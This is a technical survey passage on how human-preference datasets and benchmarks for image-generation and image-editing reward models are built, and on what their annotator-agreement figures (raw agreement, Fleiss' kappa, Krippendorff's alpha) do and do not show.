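A dataset's labels can be correct even though its images no longer resemble the output of current models. *Human Preference Score v2* criticised earlier datasets for depending on Stable Diffusion and its variants. Two years later, Ma and colleagues criticised that paper's own dataset, HPDv2, because its newest image model was Stable Diffusion 2.0.

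HPDv3 only partly solves this problem. According to the paper's list of sources, 327,763 images come from HPDv2 and another 99,880 from models released in 2022 or earlier, which together make up 39% of the dataset. About a fifth come from named models released in 2024 or later, and most of the rest come from Midjourney.

The change is clearest in editing. MagicBrush was the top editing model on Jiang and colleagues' leaderboard in October 2024. In the human rankings of EditHF-1M, it came 18th out of 23, and InstructPix2Pix came 20th. Jiang and colleagues note that four of the older methods in their set often changed the whole picture instead of editing it. A reward model can do well on pairs with such outputs by detecting that the source image is gone, but this doesn't help it much to choose between two competent edits that differ in a shadow or the shape of a hand.

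Old datasets are still used. *FestDPO*, from September 2026, used the second version of Pick-a-Pic. A month later, *Personalize at Test Time* used the first version to study 631 of its most active users. The age of the pictures matters less in that study, because the aim is to learn how people differ and few other datasets record so many choices by the same person.

Kan and colleagues added pictures from newer models, including Seedream 5.0 and Wan 2.6, to their training data. Three experts rated each picture out of 10, and the researchers kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than five points and all three experts preferred the same picture. The labels are probably very reliable, but the pairs are easy to judge.

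### One label for several qualities

Most of these datasets record one preference per pair but not the reason for it. The reason can vary, as it does in two votes that Jiang and colleagues publish as good examples. For the prompt "a cute dog is playing with a ball", the voter rejected a picture with two dogs. In an editing comparison, the voter chose the edit that looked more natural. The first vote was about following the prompt and the second about visual quality, but the data records both only as wins.

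Instructions also affect how annotators weigh these qualities. Ma and colleagues told theirs to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as the match between text and image. The ImageRewardDB guidelines explain what to do when qualities conflict, but Pick-a-Pic users had no such guidance. HPSv3 was trained on all three datasets, so its single score combines several ideas of what makes a picture better.

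Kirstain and colleagues noticed a likely effect of this in PickScore, the reward model they trained on Pick-a-Pic. PickScore chose the more attractive picture more often than the general model it was built from, sometimes even when that picture matched the prompt less closely. Users may have wanted this, but the labels don't record whether they knowingly accepted a missing detail or failed to notice it.

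Separate ratings avoid this problem if the categories are clear. EditReward-Data counts unrequested changes under instruction following, while EditHF-1M rates preservation separately, so it is more useful for studying consistency. Summaries of the smaller datasets are less dependable about which qualities were rated. For AURORA-Bench, one table by Wu and colleagues lists a single quality and another lists several, while Xu, Duan and colleagues list only an overall score.

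### Why noise does less harm in training than in testing

PickScore is good evidence that random mistakes can cancel out over a large training set. It was trained on single votes by anonymous users, yet it predicted users' choices on the Pick-a-Pic test set with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts. A tie could earn half a point, so random guessing scored 56.8%. The people described as experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they did not know what the users had in mind. PickScore also lacked this information, but it was trained on more than half a million choices by such users.

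A larger dataset does not fix outdated images or a bias that most annotators share, and developers do not rely on size alone even to offset random errors. Ma and colleagues discarded uncertain pairs and also trained HPSv3 to predict an uncertainty with each score, a method that EditReward later adapted.

A small test set cannot benefit in the same way, because wrong labels narrow the measured gap between reward models. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, the gap shrinks to $1-2e$ times its true size, and detecting it takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs. That is about 35% more pairs if 7% of labels are wrong, as in Jiang and colleagues' review, and 2.8 times as many if 20% are wrong.

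The Pick-a-Pic test set has only 500 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about ±4 points even if every label is right. PickScore led the experts by 2.5 points, or about 12 pairs. Ma and colleagues report that predicting uncertainty raised accuracy on the same test set from 70.6% to 72.8%, or about 11 pairs. If 7% of the labels were wrong, 35 pairs would be mislabeled, more than either difference. Both differences may be real, but the test set is too small to establish either.

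The most direct remedy is to collect more labels for each test pair, as HPDv2 and EditHF-1M did when they assigned more people to the test data than to the training data. If each person is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time with three people, 5.8% with five, and about 0.4% with fifteen. In practice, people tend to get the same hard pairs wrong, so extra labels reduce the error by less than this.

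### The datasets compared

In the table, "labels per pair" means the number of people who judged each pair, or who rated or ranked the images in it. A dash means the comparisons by Wu and colleagues and by Xu, Duan and colleagues do not give the number.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels per pair | Qualities rated | Release dates of the image models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | Professional annotators | Apparently 1, plus an inspector's check | Prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then an overall ranking | 2022 |
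| Pick-a-Pic | Users judging their own prompts | 1 | Overall preference | 2022–2023 |
| HPDv2 | Trained contractors | 1 in training, 10 in testing | Overall preference | 2021–2022 |
| GenAI-Bench (votes) | Visitors to a voting site | 1 | Overall preference | 2021–2024 |
| ImagenHub | Human raters | 3 | Semantic consistency and perceptual quality | 2023 or earlier |
| AURORA-Bench | Human raters | – | Probably overall quality only | 2024 or earlier |
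| HIVE | Human raters | – | Overall preference | 2023 or earlier |
| HPDv3 | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | 9–19, or 1 for Midjourney choices | Overall preference | 2021–2025 |
| EditReward-Data | Trained experts | 1 | Instruction following and visual quality | 2025 |
| EditHF-1M | Trained annotators | 3 for rankings; 5 for ratings, or 15 in testing | Visual quality, instruction following and preservation | 2022–2025 |
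| VisionPrefer | A model | No human labels | Several | 2024 or earlier |
| ADIEE | A model | No human labels | One overall score | 2025 or earlier |

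## How the main human-annotated benchmarks are built

Between September 2025 and March 2026, four research teams released benchmarks that avoid some of the faults in these earlier datasets. EditScore-ERB and EditReward-ERB cover only editing, while MMRB2 and FIRM-Bench cover both editing and text-to-image generation. All four teams collected requests, gathered images made from them, asked people to judge the images, and turned the judgements into labels. The teams handled the last two steps quite differently, so a good score means something different on each benchmark.

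Two of the four benchmarks are officially named "EditReward-Bench". Luo and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each published one in September 2025, and both papers went on to ICLR 2026. Kan and colleagues call them EditScore-ERB and EditReward-ERB, after the reward model that came with each. The two have different labels and scoring, so a score on "EditReward-Bench" means little without knowing which one was used.

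### EditScore-ERB: two specialists agree on a ranking

Luo and colleagues took instructions and source images from GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench, two existing benchmarks for editing models. They chose 13 tasks in four categories.

| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Subject | Adding, removing or replacing an object |
| Appearance | Changing colour, material, style or tone |
| Scene | Changing the background, or extracting something from the picture |
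| Advanced | Retouching a portrait, changing text, changing a movement, or making several kinds of edit at once |

The edits come from eleven image models, ranging from MagicBrush, an early editing model that now ranks near the bottom, to GPT-image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which were among the best available in 2025. Luo and colleagues chose this range to test whether a reward model can both tell good edits from bad ones and judge the output of strong models.

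For each instruction, two specialists in generative AI examined five edits drawn at random from the pool, discussed them, and ranked them once they agreed. They produced separate rankings for instruction following, consistency and what Luo and colleagues call "overall quality". This last ranking takes everything about the edit into account, so it measures overall preference rather than visual quality, which has no ranking of its own.

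The discussion is meant to catch details that one person can easily miss, such as a slightly altered face or a missing object in the background. Luo and colleagues compared four experts working alone with eight working in pairs on a subset of the data. The pairs' rankings matched one another more often than the individuals' did. They therefore had a single pair of annotators label each group of edits in the benchmark once.

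The final ranking doesn't record whether the two annotators disagreed at first, so users of the benchmark can't separate the close calls from the obvious ones. One annotator may also have persuaded the other of something that most people would not accept. Comparing several pairs of annotators gives some protection against this, but Luo and colleagues did so only on a subset.

### From one ranking to eight preference pairs

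Annotators could put edits of similar quality in the same tier. In the ranking 3|12|45, for example, edit 3 is the best, edits 1 and 2 share second place, and edits 4 and 5 share last place. Five edits can be paired in ten ways, and eight of these pairs have a winner:

- edit 3 beats edits 1, 2, 4 and 5
- edit 1 beats edits 4 and 5
- edit 2 beats edits 4 and 5

The other two pairs, 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, are ties, and Luo and colleagues discard them. In general, a ranking of $n$ edits in tiers of sizes $t_1, \dots, t_m$ gives

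$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{t_j(t_j-1)}{2}$$

preference pairs. For 3|12|45 this is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. The ranking 1|234|5 gives only seven, because three edits share a tier and make three ties. A ranking without ties gives all ten.

EditScore-ERB has 3,072 preference pairs: 944 for instruction following, 890 for consistency and 1,238 for overall preference. The same two edits can appear in all three sets, so the total overstates the number of different comparisons. The figure of 1,238 is the right one for comparing its size with that of a benchmark of overall preferences.

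Even those pairs come from fairly few rankings. Since each ranking gives at most ten pairs, there must be at least 124 groups of edits. If a typical ranking gave eight pairs, there would be about 155 groups, or roughly 12 for each of the 13 tasks. Misplacing one edit in a ranking can put up to four pairs in the wrong order.

The split of pairs across the three qualities also suggests how often annotators saw no difference. If they ranked the same 155 or so groups for each quality, consistency produced fewer than six pairs per group, about as many as a ranking with only two tiers, such as 123|45. This is plausible, because several edits of one picture may all leave the background unchanged. But the benchmark no longer includes those ties, so it cannot be used to detect a reward model that scores edits differently on consistency when people ranked them equal.

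### EditReward-ERB: three specialists score each edit

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from 500 groups of edits in seven categories. They drew these from the same pool as their training set, EditReward-Data, but kept them out of training. The pool has edits by six models: Step1X-Edit, FLUX-Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit, BAGEL, Ovis-U1 and OmniGen2. It has none by GPT-image-1 or Gemini, both of which are in EditScore-ERB.

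Holding the groups out prevents EditReward from memorising the answers, but the test still closely resembles its training data. The instructions come from the same collections, the edits come from the same six models, and the annotators used the same scoring guide. A general model used as a judge has not been trained on this similar data. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that EditReward can judge edits by other models than the same score would be for a general model.

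One person scored each edit in the training set, compared with three in the benchmark. In both, annotators gave each edit 1 to 4 points for instruction following and 1 to 4 for visual quality. A shortened version of the scoring guide follows.

| Score | Instruction following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Carries out the whole instruction and changes nothing else | Realistic and appealing, with no sign of editing |
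| 3 | Achieves the main goal but misses a small detail | Good, with minor flaws on close inspection, such as a shadow that is slightly off |
| 2 | Misunderstands the instruction or carries out only part of it, and may noticeably alter other areas | Obviously edited, with clear flaws |
| 1 | Fails completely, or returns an unrelated or corrupted picture | Unusable because of severe faults |

Wu and colleagues describe the annotators as trained specialists. Before labelling began, the annotators practised on reference examples to align their standards, and the team checked random samples during labelling.

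The paper is less clear about how three sets of scores became one label. The three specialists scored independently, cross-checked one another when they disagreed, and settled the result by majority. Scores of 4, 3 and 3 have a majority, but scores of 4, 3 and 2 do not. Wu and colleagues also mention using average scores to find groups of edits that people rated almost equally, which they favoured to make the benchmark harder.

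Close scores make the test harder and the labels less certain. With three annotators and whole-number scores, the average scores of two edits can differ by as little as a third of a point, for example when one annotator scores one edit a point higher and the other two score both the same. Agreement between annotators matters more for a benchmark like this than for one made of obvious cases.

The benchmark also asks for more than a choice between two edits. Some of its items are sets of three or four edits, and a reward model gets credit for a set only if it orders every pair in it correctly. Wu and colleagues don't say how many sets of each size there are, but most of their published accuracies fit 186 pairs, 150 sets of three and 148 sets of four, or 484 items in total. A set of three contains three pairs and a set of four contains six, so this would make

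$$186 + 3 \times 150 + 6 \times 148 = 1{,}524$$

pairwise comparisons. The paper's own summary puts the size of the benchmark at about 1,500, which supports the estimate.

### MMRB2: where the requests and images come from

Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) is Meta's benchmark for models that judge combinations of text and images. It has 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, answers that mix text with pictures, and reasoning about images. Hu and colleagues took most of the requests from the test sets of existing benchmarks, choosing them to cover different difficulty levels and types of task.

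| Text-to-image source | Pairs | Editing source | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalMuse | 390 | Emu-Edit | 329 |
| OneIG-Bench | 278 | DreamBench++ | 242 |
| R2I-Bench | 128 | New: several input images | 178 |
| WISE | 111 | New: text in the picture | 114 |
| RealUnify | 93 | RISE-Bench | 84 |
| | | HQ-Edit | 53 |

Some of these sources contain harder requests than people ordinarily make. WISE tests whether an image model can apply world knowledge, while R2I-Bench and RISE-Bench require it to reason about what the picture should show. The mix therefore tests reward models more on difficult requests than on everyday ones.

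Hu and colleagues created two of the editing tasks themselves because existing benchmarks hardly covered them. For edits involving text, such as designing a product poster, they collected 200 real pictures of objects and generated 500 more, then inspected all of them by hand. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for each picture. In the other task, an editing model combines two or three pictures, for example to show how a piece of clothing would look on a customer. An AI agent that can generate images wrote the instructions for this task and in some cases also made one or two of the input pictures.

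The text-to-image pictures come from eight models: GPT-image-1, Imagen 3, Imagen 4, Imagen 4 Ultra, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash Image, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The edits come from five: GPT-image-1, the same two Gemini models, Imagen 3 Edit and FLUX-Kontext. In 57.4% of the benchmark's pairs, both images come from the same model. Before showing the pairs to people, Hu and colleagues had nine automated judges compare the images and removed the pairs on which almost all the judges agreed.

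### MMRB2: what the annotators did

The annotators were professionals working through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, for $85 an hour. Three of them judged each pair, without knowing which models had made the images. For every pair they worked through the same form:

1. They said whether the request itself was sound.
2. They rated each image from 0 to 3 for how faithfully it followed the text and for its quality. For edits, they also rated how well it used the input picture, and if there was writing in the image, they rated that too.
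3. They gave a short reason for each quality rating.
4. They chose the image they preferred overall and said how strong the preference was.
5. They explained the choice.

The ratings in the second step correspond roughly to instruction following, consistency and visual quality, but only the overall choice in the fourth step determines the benchmark label. Asking for the ratings first probably makes annotators look more carefully, but it may also lead them to base the overall choice more on the rated qualities and less on anything else that would have mattered to them.

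The written reasons show that the pairs vary, from errors anyone can check by counting to differences of degree. In one example, both images came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and the annotators rejected the one with five people because the prompt called for a different number. In another, they preferred an edit because its backpack looked more "anime-styled".

### Six options or seven

Hu and colleagues say that annotators rated their overall preference on a 7-point scale, but the form in the paper's appendix has only six options, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". The two middle options are for annotators who are unsure or see a negligible difference. The image files published as *MMRB2_image* don't include the ratings, so they don't show which scale annotators used.

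The mention of a seventh point is probably a slip, because the rules for processing the ratings make sense only with six. Hu and colleagues count a rating of 1 or 2 as a vote for B, 3 or 4 as a tie, and 5 to 7 as a vote for A. On a six-point scale, A, B and a tie each get two ratings, which matches the form. On a seven-point scale, A would get three ratings and B only two, and the middle rating of 4 would be at the edge of the tie range.

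The number of options also changes what the rules for dropping pairs mean. Hu and colleagues removed a pair if:

- the highest and lowest ratings were more than 4 points apart
- the average rating was between 3.0 and 4.0
- the majority vote was a tie

On a scale from 1 to 6, two ratings differ by more than 4 points only if one is a 1 and the other is a 6. The first rule therefore removes a pair only when one annotator rated A significantly better and another rated B significantly better. Here is how the rules would treat some invented ratings.

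| Three ratings | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4 | 5.00 | Kept, with A as the winner |
| 6, 6, 2 | 4.67 | Kept, with A as the winner despite one vote for B |
| 6, 6, 1 | 4.33 | Dropped, because the ratings are 5 points apart |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.00 | Dropped, because the average is too close to the middle |
| 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | Dropped, because two of the three votes are ties |

A pair can therefore stay in the benchmark when one of the three annotators preferred the losing image, but only if that annotator found it just marginally better and at least one of the other two found the winning image significantly better.

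Annotators made about 17,700 judgements of some 5,900 pairs across text-to-image generation, editing and mixed text-and-image answers. Hu and colleagues kept 3,000 pairs, exactly 1,000 for each task. The three rules alone are unlikely to have produced such round numbers, so the team probably also left out some pairs that had passed. Dropping so many pairs makes the labels more reliable and also raises the measured agreement between annotators.

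At the labelling company, software also flagged pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Human reviewers then checked whether each disagreement was justified and changed ratings they considered mistaken. This will have removed some careless errors, but the three ratings for a pair are no longer fully independent. The paper doesn't report how many ratings the reviewers changed.

### FIRM-Bench: scores on a common scale

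Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, built a benchmark of individual scores instead of comparisons. Each of its 807 items is one image with a human score from 1 to 5, and the benchmark measures how close a reward model's score comes to the human score. Of the editing items, 301 are scored for execution, which is instruction following without a penalty for unrequested changes, and 256 are scored for consistency. The other 250 items are text-to-image, scored for instruction following and divided into easy and hard prompts.

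Individual scores can show whether an image is good enough to use, which a preference pair cannot. If two edits both ruin the picture, both get low scores, but a preference pair records only that one is better. Developers need to know which images are good enough to keep when they use a reward model to filter training data. However, scoring requires all annotators to mean the same thing by a score of 3, which is harder to achieve than agreement on which of two images is better.

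Zhao and colleagues describe their annotators only as "human experts". They don't report how many annotators there were, what they were expert in, how many scored each image or how disagreements were handled. They also don't name the "standard benchmarks" and "current popular models" that the material comes from. The labels may well be good, but readers can't judge this from the paper.

It is also unclear what guidelines the annotators had. The appendix defines each score in detail, but only in the prompts for the models that labelled the team's training data. Under those definitions, an edit gets 4 for consistency if it has one significant unrequested change or one or two minor ones, and a change of shadow or sharpness usually doesn't count. If the human experts used the same definitions, the team's own reward models had an advantage over judges, because they were trained on scores that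 followed those definitions. If the experts used other definitions, some of the errors the benchmark records may only reflect different understandings of what a 4 means.

The counts in the paper's appendix also show that the human scores are not evenly distributed from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write that they kept the distribution even, and their project page describes it as balanced.

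| Human score | Execution (editing) | Consistency (editing) | Instruction following (text-to-image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 73 | 67 |
| 4 | 57 | 83 | 73 |
| 3 | 108 | 82 | 50 |
| 2 | 21 | 14 | 38 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 22 |
| Number per score if balanced | 60 | 51 | 50 |

Only 7% of the consistency items have a score of 1 or 2, so the benchmark hardly tests whether a reward model recognises an edit that ruins the rest of the picture. The imbalance also favours models that give high scores indiscriminately. A program that gave every edit a 4 for consistency would be off by 0.76 points on average, while GPT-4o was off by 1.16. If every score were equally common, the best program that gave every edit the same score would be off by 1.2 points, slightly worse than GPT-4o's current figure.

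### What "fully human-annotated" covers

Zhao and colleagues call FIRM-Bench "fully human-annotated". The phrase would also fit the image-editing and text-to-image labels of the other three benchmarks, which all come from people's judgements. Human labels are an important safeguard for EditScore and the reward models in *Trust Your Critic*, because these were all trained on labels from other models.

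Models may have written some of the requests in a human-annotated benchmark. In MMRB2, they wrote the instructions for at least 292 of the 1,000 editing pairs, those for the two new tasks. The instructions in EditScore-ERB and most of those in EditReward-ERB come from earlier collections that Wu and colleagues describe as "human-vetted", which means that people checked them but did not necessarily write them. FIRM-Bench also takes its prompts from earlier benchmarks, which are unnamed.

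Model-written requests may not resemble what users ask for. Someone who wants a slogan on a photograph of a mug will probably type a few words, and may leave out details that GPT-4o would specify. A model-written request doesn't make the label wrong, though, because people can still judge which image satisfies it better.

Models can also influence which images people see. As far as the four papers disclose, this happened only in MMRB2, where the nine model judges removed pairs before the human annotators started. Luo and colleagues chose edits at random for each group, and Wu and colleagues used human scores to find difficult groups. Filtering by models is more of a concern than model-written requests, because the models that help select the test may later be evaluated on it.

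### The four designs side by side

| | EditScore-ERB | EditReward-ERB | MMRB2 (text-to-image and editing) | FIRM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,072 pairs, of which 1,238 for overall preference | 500 groups, with about 1,500 pairs | 1,000 pairs for each task | 807 scored items |
| Image models | 11 | 6 | 8 for text-to-image, 5 for editing | Not named |
| Annotators | Specialists in generative AI | Trained specialists | Professional annotators | "Human experts" |
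| People per item | 2, working together | 3, with cross-checking | 3, with later corrections | Not disclosed |
| What they gave | A ranking of five edits, with ties | Scores from 1 to 4 | A choice between two images | A score from 1 to 5 |
| Qualities with their own labels | Instruction following, consistency, overall preference | Instruction following, visual quality | Overall preference | Instruction following; consistency for edits |
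| Close cases | Ties discarded | Deliberately included | Mostly dropped | Not applicable |
| Part played by models | None disclosed in the selection or labelling | None disclosed in the selection or labelling | Wrote some requests, removed easy pairs | None disclosed in the selection or labelling |

The row on qualities is the most useful for choosing a benchmark. EditScore-ERB and FIRM-Bench are the better choices for testing whether a reward model detects unrequested changes, because they have separate labels for consistency. EditReward-ERB counts such changes under instruction following. MMRB2's annotators rated how well each edit used the input picture, but its labels record only which edit they preferred.

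Only EditReward-ERB labels visual quality separately. But its annotators did not say which edit they preferred overall, so any overall ranking depends on how one combines its two scores. Annotators for EditScore-ERB and MMRB2 gave their overall preference directly.

Unlike Pick-a-Pic, none of the four benchmarks asked the person who made a request to judge the result. This matters little when an image has the wrong number of people in it, but it matters more when two good edits differ only in how well they suit the requester's purpose.

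## What agreement between annotators shows

Annotator agreement is the usual evidence that a benchmark's labels are reliable. When people who judge the same images separately tend to give the same label, the label probably depends on the images and not just on who judged them. Published figures for image datasets range from a kappa of 0.32 to an agreement rate of 96.3%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of statistic and pairs, so the figures don't reliably show which annotators were more careful.

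### Three measures on the same scores

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. With three or more annotators, researchers average over every pair of annotators. If all three annotators choose image A, raw agreement on that comparison is 1. If they split two to one, it is 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees.

Some of this agreement is luck. Two people who toss a coin to choose between two images will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

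$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}, \qquad \bar{P}_e = \sum_j p_j^2.$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the raw agreement and $p_j$ is the share of all labels that fall in category $j$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead, and can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

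$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between two people's scores for the same image, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole dataset. (Versions of alpha differ in how they measure the distance between scores. Squared difference is the simplest.)

Suppose two annotators score four edits from 1 to 4.

| Edit | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Squared difference |
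|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The same eight scores give different agreement figures depending on the statistic. The two annotators match on two of the four edits, so raw agreement is 50%. Each score value makes up a quarter of the labels, so the agreement expected by chance is $\bar{P}_e = 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$ and $\kappa = 0.25/0.75 \approx 0.33$. The average squared difference is 0.5 between scores for the same edit and 2.86 between any two of the eight scores, so $\alpha = 1 - 0.5/2.86 \approx 0.83$.

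If the annotators instead match on B and C but give A and D opposite scores (1 against 4 and 4 against 1), raw agreement and kappa stay the same, but alpha falls to about −0.58.

### Why the figures are not comparable

Kappa depends on how common each label is. In *PairPref* (2026), a study of personalised text answers, two annotators checked 400 situations. They agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a remembered preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985. On another check they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010. Nearly all their answers on that check used the same label, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement.

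Preference pairs rarely have this problem, because researchers can shuffle the images so that "left" and "right" win about equally often. Chance agreement is then 50% and kappa is $2\bar{P} - 1$. Agreement of 78% gives a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.71 on a four-point scale with equally common scores.

Measured agreement also depends on how ties are treated. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 image pairs and could declare a tie. When neither of two annotators declared a tie, they chose the same image 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third label, Fleiss' kappa for the three annotators was 0.49.

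*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) reports that three annotators reached a majority on 98.8% of the pairs in a set of 160 image pairs, but all three agreed on only 73.8%. Raw agreement works out to about 82% from these figures, and the published Fleiss' kappa is 0.690. The majority figure is the least informative of the four, because three people choosing between two images always produce a majority unless someone declares a tie.

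Some researchers use their own measures. Ma and colleagues report "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2. But *Human Preference Score v2* reports 78.1% agreement between two HPDv2 annotators, so convergence must measure something else. Parthasarathy and colleagues had only one rater for each pair and calculated alpha over the ratings that each image model received. Their alpha therefore measures agreement about which models are good, and is of little use for judging agreement about individual images.

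### The reported figures

| Dataset or benchmark | Whose labels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | Two annotators | Raw agreement | 65.3% |
| ImageRewardDB | Two researchers | Raw agreement | 71.2% |
| Pick-a-Pic | An outside rater and the user | Accuracy, with half credit for some ties | 68.0% (random guessing: 56.8%) |
| HPDv2 (test set) | Two annotators | Raw agreement | 78.1% |
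| HPDv3 | 9–19 annotators | "Convergence" | 76.5% |
| TASTE | Two designers | Raw agreement, calculated from vote splits | About 58% |
| EditReward-Data | Experts scoring from 1 to 4 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.42 instruction following, 0.32 visual quality |
| EditReward-Data | Experts scoring from 1 to 4 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68 instruction following, 0.57 visual quality |
| EditReward-ERB | Experts scoring from 1 to 4 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.40 instruction following, 0.32 visual quality |
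| EditReward-ERB | Experts scoring from 1 to 4 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.66 instruction following, 0.61 visual quality |
| EditScore-ERB (a subset) | Four two-person teams | Strict convergence between teams | 93.3% instruction following, 95.0% consistency, 90.3% overall |
| MMRB2 | Three annotators | Agreement without ties, after removal of disputed pairs | 95.3% text-to-image, 96.3% editing |

Each comparison in Pick-a-Pic has only one vote, so agreement between users can't be calculated. The table instead gives the accuracy of the outside raters whom Kirstain and colleagues tested, which was about 26% of the way from random guessing to a perfect score.

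The figures for EditReward-ERB look mediocre or fairly good depending on the statistic. Wu and colleagues emphasise alpha because it suits an ordered scale. That is a sound reason, since kappa counts scores of 3 and 4 as just as large a disagreement as scores of 1 and 4. But the benchmark was deliberately weighted towards edits with similar scores, where a one-point disagreement can reverse the preference. Alpha penalises one-point disagreements least, so the kappas matter too. With four possible scores, chance agreement is at least 25%, so a kappa of 0.40 means that two experts gave the same score at least 55% of the time. The lower kappa for visual quality means they did so at least 49% of the time.

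A rough conversion makes these results easier to set beside the others. If scores behaved like bell-shaped measurements with a correlation of $\alpha$ between experts, two experts would put two random edits in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \alpha}{\pi},$$

which is 73% for instruction following and 71% for visual quality. This would place the experts between the annotators of ImageRewardDB and those of HPDv2. The estimate is probably generous, because the two edits in a preference pair share an instruction and tend to be closer in quality than two random edits.

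Experts agree about as closely on the training data as on the benchmark. One expert scored each training image, so the training agreement figures presumably come from a subset that several people scored. If the benchmark has better labels, it is because three people scored each edit rather than because they agreed more closely.

### Agreement depends on the pairs and the question

HPDv2 best illustrates how agreement depends on which models are compared, because the same team of annotators judged images from many models. They agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2% when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For two other early models, FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, agreement was 61.6%. Researchers could therefore raise the agreement they report by about 30 points just by comparing models of very different quality.

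Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. When Luo and colleagues had four experts judge edits alone, strict convergence was 90.3% for instruction following, 82.9% for consistency and 79.1% for overall preference. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) shows a similar pattern for edits that repaint a picture in another style, using Cohen's kappa, the two-person counterpart of Fleiss' kappa. In the more controlled of its two studies, kappa was 0.663 for how well the content was preserved and 0.547 for overall preference. In the other, the figures were 0.515 and 0.416.

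A narrow question doesn't guarantee agreement, though. The annotators in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) had to check only the details stated in the prompt and ignore how attractive or typical the image was. Their average kappa was 0.681, but pairs of annotators ranged from 0.405 to 0.874.

Training can also raise agreement. In *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on video generation, five professional annotators repeated calibration rounds until their agreement stopped changing, and reached a kappa of 0.68. Calibration gives annotators a shared understanding of the scale, but it may also teach them to give the answer their colleagues expect, and kappa does not separate the two effects.

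### Dropping the disputed pairs

Imagine annotators who pick the better image 95% of the time when the difference is clear and 60% of the time when it is close. Two of them agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905 \quad \text{(clear pairs)}, \qquad 0.60^2 + 0.40^2 = 0.52 \quad \text{(close pairs)}.$$

Annotators agree about 71% of the time on an even mix of close and clear pairs. If the researchers drop the close pairs, agreement rises to about 90%, even though the annotators are no better than before.

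Hu and colleagues calculated MMRB2's agreement figures of 95.3% and 96.3% after removing disputed pairs, which left about half of the original set, and after reviewers had changed some of the ratings. The figures therefore don't measure how often people would agree on the pairs originally collected. They do show that few of the remaining pairs have a dissenting vote. For text-to-image, the share is roughly 7% if the statistic compares annotators with one another, or 14% if it compares each annotator with the majority.

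Researchers can't see which pairs are truly close, so in practice they filter by the annotators' votes, which also inflates measured agreement. Suppose three of the imaginary annotators judge every pair in the even mix, and the researchers keep only the unanimous ones. They will keep 86% of the clear pairs and 28% of the close ones. Measured agreement on the remaining pairs is 100%, but it would be 100% even if the annotators had tossed coins, because only unanimous pairs were kept. About a quarter of the remaining pairs are close ones on which the three annotators happened to agree. A fourth annotator, who had no part in the selection, would match the labels only about 85% of the time.

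Dropping disputed pairs still makes the labels more accurate. In this example, a majority vote on all the pairs would get 18% of the labels wrong, compared with about 6% after filtering. But the agreement figure after filtering overstates the labels' accuracy. MMRB2's rules are looser than unanimity, so its figure should overstate accuracy by less.

### Agreement reached by discussion

In EditScore-ERB, two specialists rank each group of edits together and settle their disagreements by discussion. Luo and colleagues found that, under the strictest threshold, convergence on consistency was 95.00% for such pairs and 82.88% for experts working alone, a difference of 12.12 percentage points. The difference was 11.26 points for overall preference and only 3.04 for instruction following.

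The published percentages for consistency match 92 of 111 comparisons for individuals and 133 of 140 for teams. If those are the real counts, the gain on consistency is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on instruction following amounts to about three comparisons. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from teammates talking to each other. Averaging the rankings of two people who never spoke would probably also give more stable results than using one person's, and the study had no such group.

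Luo and colleagues also found that a single team matched the majority of all the teams more than 97% of the time, and used this to justify having just one team label each item. This is weak evidence because the majority includes the team being tested. If four teams chose between two edits by tossing coins, each would still match the majority 80% of the time, excluding even splits. Experts working alone matched their own group's majority between 95% and 98% of the time, depending on the quality, so a high match rate doesn't do much to justify the discussion either.

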